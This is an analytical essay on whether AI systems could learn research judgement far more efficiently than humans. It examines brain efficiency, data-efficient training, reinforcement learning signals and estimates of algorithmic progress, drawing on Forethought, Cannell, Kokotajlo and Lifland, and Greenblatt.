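Research on tutoring gives a rough idea of how much people gain from better teaching. In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that students with a personal tutor scored about two standard deviations higher than students in an ordinary class. A 2020 review of controlled trials found an average gain of about 0.4 standard deviations. These results make 300 look optimistic, but they don't rule out a large gain, because the students had a better teacher for weeks or months, not a whole childhood of ideal lessons.

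Good lessons could improve research taste directly. A student who sees a hundred well-chosen cases, each with an explanation of why the experiment misled people, will probably learn more than from a thousand random laboratory records. But someone has to know the right explanation before putting it in the lesson. A chess program can produce superhuman games by playing against itself, because the rules determine who won. A superhuman demonstration of research would require experiments that show the choices were good and use computing power.

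Better data would also make the brain less undertrained, so multiplying the two gains counts part of the benefit twice. According to the Chinchilla formula, better balance is worth 210 lifetimes of ordinary data. Data 300 times as informative would be worth 300 lifetimes to a brain-sized network. The product is about 64,000, but the formula gives only about 4,300 when it includes both improvements. This overlap and the smaller gain from better balance lower Forethought's upper total from 14 orders of magnitude to about 10. Forethought also removed four orders. The agreement is partly luck, since the formula describes transformers and text, but it suggests that the size of Forethought's cut was reasonable.

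### What biology imposes on the brain's algorithms

The brain's signals are slow. They travel at around 100 metres a second in the fastest nerve fibres and far slower in many others, while signals in electronic wires travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. A neuron also needs roughly 10 milliseconds to combine its inputs and pass on a result. People can recognise an object in a little over a tenth of a second, which leaves time for only a dozen or so steps in a row. The brain compensates by doing a huge number of things at once.

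This rules out some efficient methods. A calculator that had to find the sine of any angle in two steps would need an enormous table of stored answers, but with a few hundred steps it could calculate the answer from a short formula. The brain may be full of such tables because it has to react before a predator arrives. Its methods are limited further because longer connections take up more space and energy, so neurons mostly connect to their neighbours.

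Brains also cannot share weights, or connection strengths, between different places. An artificial network for recognising images can learn to detect an edge once and then apply the same weights everywhere in the picture. In a brain, a synapse sits in one place, so each patch of the visual system has to learn about edges from what appears in its own part of the view. A transformer uses the same weights for every word in a text, so it can learn from all of them at once. Weight sharing helps with patterns that recur in many places, but it is less clear whether it would help with judging research, since good judgement often means noticing that two similar-looking situations differ.

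The limit that matters most for taste is how the brain adjusts its connections. Engineers train nearly all artificial networks by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output to calculate whether strengthening each connection would have increased or reduced the error. A synapse can respond only to nearby activity, chiefly that of the two neurons it joins, and to chemicals such as dopamine that reach large areas of the brain at once. Suppose 10,000 connections contribute to a bad decision, but only 50 were at fault. Backpropagation identifies those 50, whereas a general signal that things went badly weakens all 10,000, so the brain needs many more examples to sort the good connections from the bad.

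Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain is this limited. Exact backpropagation would require signals to travel backwards through connections as strong as the forward ones, but nerve fibres carry signals in only one direction. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that simulated networks can still learn when the backward connections have random, fixed strengths, because the forward connections adjust to fit them. Two years later, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that methods of this kind did much worse than backpropagation at recognising images in ImageNet, a large and difficult collection. Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and others argued in 2020 that feedback connections in the cortex might carry approximate error signals as small differences in activity. Experimenters have found hints of such signals in animals, but nobody has established that the brain learns this way.

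The brain's learning rule may not be worse than backpropagation, even if it is different. In 2024 Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues simulated networks that first settle into the activity that would have given the right answer and then adjust their connections to match. These networks beat backpropagation when they had to learn from one example at a time or adapt to changing conditions, which resembles a researcher's situation more than a language model's. But Hinton said in 2023 that backpropagation might be better than whatever the brain does, because language models stored far more knowledge than any person in perhaps a hundredth as many connections. They could both be right if backpropagation stores more knowledge in each connection and the brain learns more from each example. In that case, replacing the brain's rule with backpropagation would reduce costs without improving taste.

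AI hardware has its own constraints. Forethought mentions the overhead of moving data in and out of memory. It also notes that evolution developed the brain's hardware and algorithms together, which AI systems could not do during a rapid burst of software progress. Its range of 3 to 100 covers all the constraints and offsets together, and no measurement supports either end.

### Better genes and better learning rules

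People differ in ability partly because they carry different versions of thousands of genes, each with a tiny effect. Nobody has the favourable version of all of them. Forethought suggests that combining the favourable versions and adding more genetic changes of the same kind could raise human intelligence by more than 100 IQ points.

A simple model shows why geneticists take such possibilities seriously. Suppose that 1,000 genes affect a trait, that each has two equally common versions, and that their effects are equal and add up. Someone with all the best versions would then be 45 standard deviations above the average, whereas a gain of 100 IQ points is less than seven standard deviations. A designer could produce such a person even though chance practically never does.

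Selective breeding can push animals far outside their natural range. When Canadian researchers raised a chicken breed from 1957 and one from 2005 on the same feed, the modern birds weighed more than four times as much at eight weeks. Modern birds are also prone to weak legs and heart failure, which suggests that the effects of selection do not add up harmlessly forever. Nor can anyone say what a person with an IQ 200 points above average would be like, since IQ only ranks people against a population.

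Forethought converts IQ into training efficiency using a rough calculation in which doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning adds about 30 points. A gain of 100 points then takes 3.3 doublings, or ten times the computation. There is good evidence that genetic differences exist, but this conversion has not been well measured, and the 100 points are outside the range anyone has observed.

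An AI has no genes, so the gain applies to it only by analogy. The tastularity argument uses this analogy, reasoning that if small differences between human brains matter so much, AI developers could deliberately search for similar changes to an AI's design. But genes that improve thinking presumably do so by improving the brain's wiring or how it learns. Forethought's list has separate entries for both, so the gain from genes is probably also double-counted.

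An AI might have better learning rules than the brain because evolution cannot plan ahead. In a giraffe, the nerve that connects the brain to the voice box runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up. Each small step in evolution had to work in a living animal, so no ancestor could reroute the nerve. The brain's learning rules may contain similar inefficiencies that have survived because every small change to them made things worse.

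Forethought also argues that AIs could write far more complicated learning algorithms than the brain's, which has to fit into a genome of about 10⁹ bits. This is a weaker reason, because lack of space does not seem to prevent better algorithms. Programmers can describe a transformer and its training method in a few hundred lines of code, a tiny fraction of what the genome could hold. The genome's size limit matters more for built-in knowledge. An AI could put facts directly into a new system instead of having it learn them, but only facts that someone had already discovered.

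This gain bears more directly on research taste than the other six. A better learning rule could let a researcher draw the right lesson from one failed experiment instead of five. The range of 3 to 30 is a guess, as Forethought largely acknowledges.

### Ten bits a second

People have to coordinate through speech and writing, which are slow. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, estimated in 2024 that conscious human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. A good typist produces about 10 characters a second, and each adds about one bit because the rest of the text makes most letters easy to guess. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in memory contests and video games, although the senses take in around a billion bits a second. Other neuroscientists object that the figure leaves out unconscious work such as keeping one's balance, but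 explaining a research idea to a colleague is limited by the conscious rate.

AIs could exchange much more information than people can. Each token a language model writes is one of perhaps 100,000, so it conveys at most 17 bits. The model's internal state might consist of 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 160,000 bits, and one copy could pass the whole state to another. Most of those bits would be redundant, and the receiving copy could pick up the sender's mistakes along with its insights. That may be why Forethought expects a channel 10,000 times wider to give large teams a gain of only 3 to 10 times.

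Much of this gain is faster teamwork, but some of it is relevant to taste. Experienced researchers often can't explain why an experiment looks unpromising, and the company loses their judgement when they leave. Copies of an AI could share such judgement without putting it into words. The low rate of conscious thought also suggests a person can weigh only one or two explanations at a time, while an AI might compare hundreds against the same result.

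### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Cannell disputes that there is much room to improve on the brain. He was answering the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had estimated that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than physics allows, because neurons have to pump thousands of ions for every signal. The physical minimum is Landauer's limit, the energy needed to erase one bit, which is about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature.

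Cannell replies that Yudkowsky treats a synapse like a simple switch. He says a synapse multiplies signals, which takes about 100,000 charged particles at 8-bit precision. It also has to store and adjust the connection's strength, and sending signals along the brain's wiring takes energy too. Counting all this, he concludes that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the limit for a conventional computer of its size. He believes its circuits are nearly as good, because it can recognise a scene in so few steps.

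*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) disputes Cannell's physics. Cannell allowed about 50 times Landauer's limit for erasing a bit reliably, but in principle a machine could recover most of that energy. He estimated that a multiplication uses about 6,000 electronvolts, while the theoretical minimum for a digital one is less than 0.32. Physics also sets no minimum energy for moving information, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. In the comments, Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which do not recover energy, and agreed that he should say so more carefully.

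A 2023 prize contest drew more than 100 comments on the argument. One winner calculated that an ordinary type of coaxial cable would break Cannell's supposed limit on wiring. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), the organiser began the contest very sympathetic to Cannell's view and ended it much more sceptical, though he judged the entries as a layman.

Physicists interviewed by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy also had different expectations. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near Landauer's limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert presumed that evolution has highly optimised the brain's use of energy, because the brain uses so much of it. Both could be right, because evolution could have found the best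 brain it could build from living cells, and that brain could still be far less efficient than physics allows.

None of this settles how efficient the brain's software is. Energy efficiency is about how much energy each operation uses, while software determines how many operations a task needs. A simple sorting method that swaps neighbours needs about 500 billion comparisons to sort a million numbers, while a good method needs about 20 million. Even a perfectly energy-efficient chip would waste almost all of its work if it ran the simple method. A commenter in the thread *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) similarly objects that the computation needed to imitate a synapse may be very different from the computation needed for thinking.

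Cannell also has a separate argument about software. He thinks there is essentially one good method of learning, which evolution found several times and AI researchers found again. Given that method, he thinks intelligence depends mainly on how much computation goes into training. In his favour, he predicted the success of larger neural networks well before it happened. In the comments on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, he calls this argument "softer and less quantitative" than the one about energy, and he expects some room for better software, though not much. One critic there replies that his best evidence concerns vision and reveals little about general reasoning. This is a good objection, because evolution has had more than 500 million years to refine animal vision, while nobody did scientific research until very recently.

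Cannell's view also leaves more room for improvement than it first appears to. He describes the human brain as an ordinary primate brain with about ten times as much training computation, mostly because it is three times larger and childhood lasts three times as long. If that increase was enough to produce language and everything that followed, a further thousandfold increase might produce a far better researcher without any improvement in the learning method.

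An AI could have that much computation because it does not need to fit inside a skull or run on 20 watts. If it used 1,000 times the brain's power, its electricity would cost about two dollars an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. Cannell accepts that machines could greatly surpass people in this way but argues that companies would need years to make enough chips, which is mainly a reason to expect slower progress. Forethought leaves these gains off its list because it holds computing power fixed.

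### Which of these gains would improve research taste?

A researcher with better taste makes more progress from the same few, slow and costly results. Most of the gain from correcting the brain's undertraining would be in reducing the compute needed to train a mind, and leaving out irrelevant lessons would also reduce it. Faster signals would speed up thinking, and easier coordination would mostly help teams. The gains most likely to improve taste are better learning rules, better "genes" and whatever part of the physical constraints affects learning. Multiplied together, these give a factor of between 27 and 30,000, even if we count the full range for the physical constraints. Including better lessons raises this to between 81 and 9,000,000.

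These figures still measure savings in computation rather than experiments, and they probably overlap. But leaving out every efficiency gain is too strict. A company that could train the same mind with a thousandth of the computing power could use its existing chips to train a much larger mind, which would probably learn more from each experiment, or to give the AI far longer to think about each result.

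## Which inefficiencies of current neural networks could be removed?

Current AI systems need far more computation than a person to learn a profession, so Forethought adds two to six orders of magnitude to its list of gains beyond human learning. This part of the estimate has better support than the rest because people already learn this efficiently. But such efficiency may not be possible on computer chips, and an AI company may not find the method.

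### The gap between AI training and human learning

In what it calls a "very toy calculation", Forethought assumes that the first AI able to automate AI research will take 10²⁸ operations to train, about 500 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. It puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ operations, a ten-thousandth of the AI's training. Forethought also assumes that the trained AI does an expert's work with no more computation than the expert's brain uses, so the AI is less efficient than a human only in learning.

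The figure for the brain is based on *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. The method he trusts most counts the signals that pass through synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each of which passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Another method scales up from computer models of the eye and the visual cortex, and a third calculates an upper limit from the brain's energy use.

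Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain, and puts the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. His figures estimate how much computation would probably be enough with the right software, so the minimum could be lower.

If the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second, it performs between 10²² and 10²⁶ over 30 years. That is two to six orders of magnitude fewer than the 10²⁸ operations assumed for training the AI. Forethought's whole range therefore comes from uncertainty about the brain and does not include any uncertainty about the AI. If training the AI could take anywhere from 10²⁷ to 10²⁹ operations, the gap would be one to seven orders of magnitude.

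The comparison may also make AI training look more wasteful than it is. A person's 10²⁴ operations produce one expert, while a single training run produces a system that knows something about medicine, law and several hundred programming languages and dialects. Some of the extra computation goes into this breadth. The 10²⁴ also leaves out the computation evolution used to shape the brain people are born with. This is a smaller obstacle to efficient AI training than it sounds, because the genome holds far less information than the weights of a large model, and a company can reuse what earlier models learned instead of repeating evolution each time.

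For research taste, in any case, the number of examples a learner needs matters more than the computation.

### Learning from less text

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is over 100,000 times as many. Children also learn from sight, touch and conversation, but children who are born blind learn to speak well, so sight can't explain most of the difference.

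Neural networks need so many examples partly because each example changes each weight only slightly. A larger change would damage what the network had already learned. A network therefore retains little of a fact that appears only once in its training text, while a person may remember a fact for life after reading it once.

Kokotajlo and Lifland suspect that data-efficient learning is necessary for science but not for engineering. Engineers can get test results on their code within minutes, thousands of times a day, while a researcher who wants to know which ideas still work in the largest models may see only a few results a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance that the step from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher would be a scientific problem of this kind, which human researchers would need about 2 to 15 years to solve without AI help.

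Researchers have begun to measure how much data better training methods can save. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computing power. The usual remedies for limited data are to repeat the text or enlarge the model, but when they took either too far, the model began to memorise the text and got worse at predicting new text. They then increased weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling every weight towards zero, to as much as 30 times the usual strength. With this change, each larger model they tried predicted new text better, up to 1.4 billion parameters.

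Training several models from different random starting points and averaging their predictions worked better still, because the models learn different patterns from the same text. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the best result that Kim and colleagues predicted for a single model of any size. They extrapolated that a large ensemble of large models would learn as much from the text as the standard method would from 5.17 times as much text. In a test on mathematical text, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat a standard model trained on 73 billion.

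Others have gone further on Slowrun, a benchmark that fixes the training text at 100 million tokens, about what a child hears. One method, which trains a varied group of models with many passes over the text, has reached 12.9 times the baseline's data efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, that is a little over a fifth of the 100,000-fold difference between Llama 3.1 and a child. The comparison is loose because the baseline is a small model, and no one knows whether a large one would gain as much.

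These methods need less data but more computation. An ensemble of eight models that each read the text 16 times uses 128 times as much computation as one model that reads it once. Forethought's scale counts operations, so these methods do worse on it. They could still be very worthwhile for research taste, because running experiments can take far more computation than learning from their records. Wang and colleagues' 2,653 experiments used about 172,000 hours of chip time. If each record is 5,000 tokens long, a model with 100 billion parameters could read all the records in under six chip-hours. Reading them 128 times would take about 700 chip-hours, or 0.4% of what the experiments took. A company would happily use that much extra computation to learn a little more from each result.

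But extra passes bring less and less. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), earlier work found that text is almost as good as new for the first four passes, after which the gains shrink quickly. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, measured how this changes with scale. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and fitted a formula for how much new text the repeated text is worth:

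effective data = D × (1 + R(1 − e^(−r/R)))

D is the amount of text, r is the number of extra passes over it, and R is the limit on what those passes can add. For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, the values fitted by Qin and colleagues make R about 4, so repetition can make the text at most as useful as five times as much new text. Extrapolating to 100 billion parameters lowers R to about 0.5 and the maximum to 1.5 times. That is a very long extrapolation, and Qin and colleagues did not test ensembles. Their formula also gives a higher limit when a model has little text for its size, as a large model with a few thousand research records would.

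Rewriting training text is another way to learn more from it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had a language model rephrase each document up to 32 times, which helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real text. Cutting each document into pieces and inserting a written explanation of how each piece leads to the next raised this to 1.80 times. For research, this would mean having an AI write out why an experiment ended as it did, then training on the explanation. But the explanations in the study came from Llama 3.1 8B, which had been trained on 15 trillion tokens. The researchers argue that the gain doesn't come only from this larger model's knowledge, but they have not yet shown that a model can do as well with explanations it writes for itself.

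Training can be made faster in ways that require more data. Nous Research's *Efficient pretraining with token superposition* describes a method in which a model reads and predicts tokens in groups for the first 20 to 40% of training. The company reports that this makes training two to three times faster without changing the finished model's design. In its main example, though, the faster run needed 2 trillion tokens to match the ordinary run's performance at 1.05 trillion. The method would therefore not help a researcher who has to learn from few results.

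### Narrow lessons and short memories

Networks also apply what they learn too narrowly. In 2023 Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues trained language models on invented facts, such as that a certain person had composed a certain piece of music. The models could name the piece when asked what the person had composed, but when asked who composed the piece, they did no better than chance. They answered such questions easily when the fact was in the prompt, so the problem was how training had stored it.

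A second experiment, closer to research, was done in 2025 by Keyon Vafa and colleagues. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems until it predicted their positions very accurately, then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. The law of gravity implied by its answers made no sense and differed between groups of solar systems. The network had learned to continue orbits without learning what causes them. An AI that learned about experiments in this way could predict the next result in a familiar series but would predict poorly when the architecture changed, which is when a company most needs good judgement.

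Developers can partly fix this by putting the relevant records in the prompt, where models reason about them more flexibly, or by having a model write out what follows from a fact and adding that to the training text. Both methods help only with connections that a person or model looks for. A researcher with good taste also notices connections nobody asked about, such as a failure in image models that explains a strange result in language models.

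A model also does not retain what it learns from its prompt. Companies usually stop changing a model's weights when they release it, so an agent that has worked on a project for a week keeps only what is in its context or its notes. Notes can record that a method failed, but they are much worse at conveying the feeling that a learning curve looks wrong.

A model could keep learning by training further on each day's work, but this damages what it learned earlier. Psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. The same weights serve many skills, so a change that improves one skill can ruin another. Developers can mix old examples in with the new, or slow down changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, as a DeepMind team did in 2017. These methods reduce forgetting, but none yet lets a large model learn from experience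 for years as a person does.

Lasting learning matters for taste because the consequences of a research decision arrive late. A team may choose an architecture in January and discover in June that it does not scale. The person who chose it remembers why it looked promising and becomes more wary of similar reasons. An agent without lasting memory can read that the decision failed, but its judgement does not improve. A company whose AI could learn lastingly would gain more from such a lesson than a human team would, because one update could pass it to every copy.

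### One result at the end of a long attempt

Companies now train models on long tasks with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. If the score is only pass or fail, each attempt yields at most one bit of information, and an average of 0.08 bits if one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

Predicting ordinary text gives a model far more information than reinforcement learning on tasks graded pass or fail, because every token tests the model's predictions. At two or three bits per token, 50,000 tokens of text contain over 100,000 bits, though many of these are noise that no model could predict. An attempt of the same length graded only pass or fail yields at most one bit. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2025 that reinforcement learning gives leading models between a thousand and a million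 times less information per hour of training than predicting text does.

The single score also does not show which choices produced it. Suppose an agent makes 200 decisions in a research project, and the resulting model is slightly better than the previous one. The training method strengthens all 200, including the bad ones, and needs many more projects to tell the good from the bad. This is tolerable for programming exercises that take minutes, but if each project uses a thousand hours of chip time, a company can't afford many repetitions.

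Scoring each step helps when someone can tell good steps from bad. In 2023 OpenAI collected 800,000 human judgements on individual steps in solutions to maths problems. A model trained on these judgements picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, against 72% for a model trained only on final answers. Mathematicians know whether a step is valid, but the safety researchers in Anthropic's test of research taste often disagreed about which proposal was better.

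Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine training tasks that would teach the missing skills. An AI might try to improve on the best published method, predict the result of an experiment before it runs, or predict the most promising discoveries of the past six months using only earlier knowledge. They warn that the true answers to such tasks can be very hard to get, which could leave developers without a workable training method. This problem is smallest for predicting experimental results, and a forecast of a whole learning curve provides many numbers to check instead of one.

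Progress on Atari games shows how much less data neural networks can need. In 2015 DeepMind's DQN learned to play them from 200 million frames each, or about 38 days of play. Six years later, EfficientZero reached similar scores with a five-hundredth of the data, about two hours per game. It learned to predict what would happen next and then practised its choices on those predictions. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite the progress from DeepMind's AlphaGo to EfficientZero as a reason to expect that human researchers would overcome this kind of inefficiency within years rather than decades. The same approach could work in research if an AI learned to predict experiments well enough to practise on its own forecasts. However, an Atari game's rules are fixed, while an AI researcher would have to forecast experiments on models that change with each generation.

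### Equal effort and fresh starts

A standard transformer performs about the same number of operations for every token, whether that token finishes a common phrase or is the decisive step in an argument. Developers have already eliminated some of this waste. Reasoning models generate thousands of extra tokens on hard problems and few on easy ones. A small model can draft the easy words for a large one to check, which typically makes text generation two to three times faster. In 2024, a DeepMind team let tokens skip some of a network's layers, which made models over 50% faster to run with no loss of quality.

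Removing the rest of this waste would give an AI more time to think about each result. More thinking made models better at choosing experiments in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, but only by a small factor. This waste probably harms research taste less than any other defect of current networks.

Retraining from scratch does more harm. When a company changes a model's basic architecture, it usually can't reuse the old weights, so the new model starts from random ones and learns everything again. Each human generation also has to learn from scratch, but it has years to do so. If AI research sped up eightfold, a three-month training run would have to take 11 days to keep pace.

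Forethought models this by assuming that a company uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of improving its AI. In a typical case, research speed then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five. The chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one barely changes, staying just under 60%.

A new model can also learn from its predecessor's answers, which is called distillation. When Kim and colleagues trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight, it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. If taste transfers as easily, a model with a new architecture would not have to learn it again from experience. But some of the taste it inherited would be out of date, because the old model's taste is about the old architecture.

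### How fast have algorithms improved?

Published estimates of how fast researchers have removed waste so far differ by a factor of 20, which makes it hard to judge from them how much remains. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level falls about threefold a year. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated a rate of about sixfold. In the same month, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calculated a rate of 16 to 60 times a year for what he calls catch-up progress.

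| Estimate | Fall in computation per year | Years to gain a factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 8.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 5.1 |
| Scher, median across levels of ability | 16 times | 3.3 |
| Scher, weighted average | 60 times | 2.2 |

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. The first covers 2012 to 2023 and measures how well models predict text after their initial training. The second combines scores from many benchmarks, so it also counts improvements made after that stage. Scher studied models from 2023 to 2025 and measured the least computation needed to match a score that another model had already reached. This method selects the most efficient model at each level, including any tuned to do well on the benchmarks.

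Catching up is also easier than leading, because a small model can learn from the answers of a large one without the large model's training compute being counted in its total. Scher's rate may therefore be right about how quickly the compute needed to match existing abilities falls, but far too high for how quickly new methods could improve the best models. Forethought uses an intermediate estimate of about fourfold a year. It starts from a doubling time of eight or nine months for training efficiency and shortens it to six months to allow for later improvements.

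Past rates of improvement show that early methods were wasteful, but not how much waste remains. Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from one invention, the transformer, so the steady yearly rate is partly an average over rare large steps. Researchers could find another such step soon, or there might be none left.

The gains also concern computational efficiency. Llama 3.1 uses computation much more efficiently than the models of 2012, but it was trained on thousands of times as much text. Ten more years of the same kind of progress could close Forethought's gap of four orders of magnitude while leaving AI systems almost as dependent on large numbers of examples as they are now.

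Progress before a SAR arrives leaves less room for improvement afterwards. If software gets three times more efficient each year and the SAR arrives two years later than expected, training it may take only a ninth of the computation. The gap to human efficiency would then have shrunk by almost one order of magnitude before the first SAR started work.

### Are there much better architectures?

Kokotajlo and Lifland give no example of the architectures they expect to be much more efficient than neural networks. The human brain is good evidence that neural networks can learn from far fewer examples than today's do, but since it is a neural network itself, it is not evidence about alternatives to them.

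Researchers have built such alternatives for narrow tasks. In 2015 Brenden Lake and colleagues wrote a program that learned to recognise an unfamiliar handwritten character from a single example by working out the pen strokes that could have produced it. Its error rate was 3.3%, slightly lower than people's 4.5% and much lower than that of the neural networks of the time. But the program's efficiency depended on knowledge about strokes that Lake's team had built in, and nobody knows how to supply the equivalent for research.

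For years, neural networks also made worse predictions than methods based on decision trees when working from ordinary tables of data, such as patient records with a few thousand rows. In 2025 Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues presented TabPFN, a transformer trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. Given a new table of up to 10,000 rows, it makes better predictions in about three seconds than the older methods do after four hours of tuning. It learned how to learn well from little data by practising on these small problems, and did not need a new kind of architecture.

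An AI company could try the same for research taste by creating millions of small research problems with known answers, many of which could come from tiny training runs. This would probably teach an AI to draw sound conclusions from a few results, but problems about what happens at the largest scale would still be too expensive to produce in bulk.

The case for large improvements within neural networks is therefore much stronger than the case for something beyond them. A high ceiling does not require a different kind of system, since the transformer, which brought the largest past gain, is also a neural network.

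### Can scale make up for slow learning?

Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he had been unimpressed by most supposed limits of current methods, since deep learning had overcome one after another. The two exceptions were continual learning and data efficiency. He saw some progress on both but would not have been surprised if it had covered only a small part of the distance to the human level. He also thought it plausible that AI systems would reach that level within a few years.

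He doubts, however, that AI systems need to overcome either limit before they can speed up AI research dramatically. Larger versions of current systems, trained on far more varied and longer tasks, might automate all or nearly all of it. Learning from every deployed copy at once could compensate for learning slowly from each example. Large collections of notes and regular updates to the weights could substitute for continual learning. The faster research would then soon produce the missing methods.

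Collecting more data can make up for an AI's need for more examples in some parts of research taste but not others. Suppose an AI needs 100 times as many examples as a person to learn the same lesson. If a human researcher closely follows 200 small experiments a year, the AI needs 20,000, which a company running 1,000 a day would produce in under three weeks. But if the lesson concerns full-sized training runs, and the company completes ten a year, the AI would need 1,000 runs, or a century's worth, to learn what a person could learn from ten. Running more copies of the AI would not help, because they would all depend on the same ten results.

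Whether Kokotajlo is right also affects how much research taste could improve beyond the first SAR. If scale can make up for slow learning, the first SAR will match the best human researcher while still needing many more examples than a person does. Making it learn more efficiently could then improve its taste a great deal. If scale is not enough, developers will have to make AI systems learn about as efficiently as people before they can build an SAR. The first SAR would then already have most of these gains, and further improvement would depend much more on the uncertain gains from learning better than humans do.

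## How much research taste would those efficiency gains buy?

Forethought estimates that software could improve by 2 to 6 orders of magnitude to match human learning, and by another 4 to 10 before it reaches its effective limits, for a total of 6 to 16. The effective compute that companies use for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Forethought treats the total as 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace.

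The total measures efficiency, which a company can use in several ways. If a new training method needs only a tenth of the computing power, the company can train a smaller model that is just as good and run more copies of it, make each copy think faster, or use as much computing power as before to train a better model. Only the last option directly improves research taste.

For the same reason, we can infer little about taste from a forecast of research output. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model that extends current growth in computing power and algorithms. In most of its simulations, AI efficiency rises 1,000-fold to 10-million-fold by 2035, and research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold. A company could get much of that extra output from more chips and automated labour, even if none of its AIs chose experiments better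 than the best human does.

### Measuring downwards and upwards

Suppose an old training method reaches a middling score with 100 units of computing power and would need a million units to reach a high score. A new method reaches the middling score with 10 units and the high score with 100. The new method is 10 times as efficient if we measure downwards, by how much less computing power it needs to match the old method's score at 100 units. It is 10,000 times as efficient if we measure upwards, by how much more computing power the old method would need to match the new method's score at 100 units.

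The two answers differ whenever a method's advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did.

Downward measurements are much easier, because researchers only have to train small models until they match an old result. To measure upwards, they would have to run the old method at a scale nobody can afford. Davidson and Houlden, who built Forethought's model, therefore start mainly from downward measurements and adjust them. They estimate how many doublings of the number of AI copies would be as useful as the better model a company gets by doubling its training efficiency. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, so they use 2.

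Kokotajlo and Lifland think a factor of 2 is too small to capture abilities that the old method might never reach. They are right that downward measurements can miss new abilities. But they offer no alternative figure and admit that upward gains are harder to measure.

To convert efficiency into taste, we need upward measurements, because effective compute is defined by how much more computing power the older methods would need. Forethought intends its 6 to 16 orders of magnitude as an upward measurement, but not all the parts are measured that way. The gap between AI training and human learning is measured downwards, by comparing the computation each needs to reach the same ability, and it could be larger if measured upwards. The gain from correcting the brain's shortage of data is about 210 times when measured upwards, instead of 49,000. The total could therefore be too high or too low.

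### Greenblatt's exchange rate

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that a tenfold increase in effective compute lets a company run 3 times as many copies of its AI, each thinking 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more skilled on the scale of human professionals. After six such increases, the company has 729 times as many copies (he rounds this to 1,000), each nearly 4 times as fast and about 7.2 standard deviations more skilled. He describes this as one plausible way to divide the gains, not necessarily the best.

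Forethought applies the estimate to a company with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed. A million-fold efficiency gain would give the company 30 million AIs thinking at 120 times human speed. Each would surpass the top human expert by about three times the gap between the top and median experts, or about one such gap for every two orders of magnitude of efficiency gain.

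Greenblatt's own figures give a slightly lower rate. He places the few best researchers at an AI company 4.5 standard deviations above the median of a field of two million people, and the company's median employee 1.5 above it. The jump between them is 3 standard deviations, so 7.2 standard deviations make 2.4 jumps. He also tried a method without effective compute. If AIs needed two years to go from the level of the median employee to that of the best few, another five years of progress at the same rate would add 2.5 jumps.

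His figure of 1.2 standard deviations comes mainly from exams that both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 took. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the law school admission test and 1.9 in calculus. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5. In programming and mathematics contests, each of OpenAI's models o1-preview, o1 and o3 scored about one standard deviation higher than its predecessor, and OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the computing power of o1.

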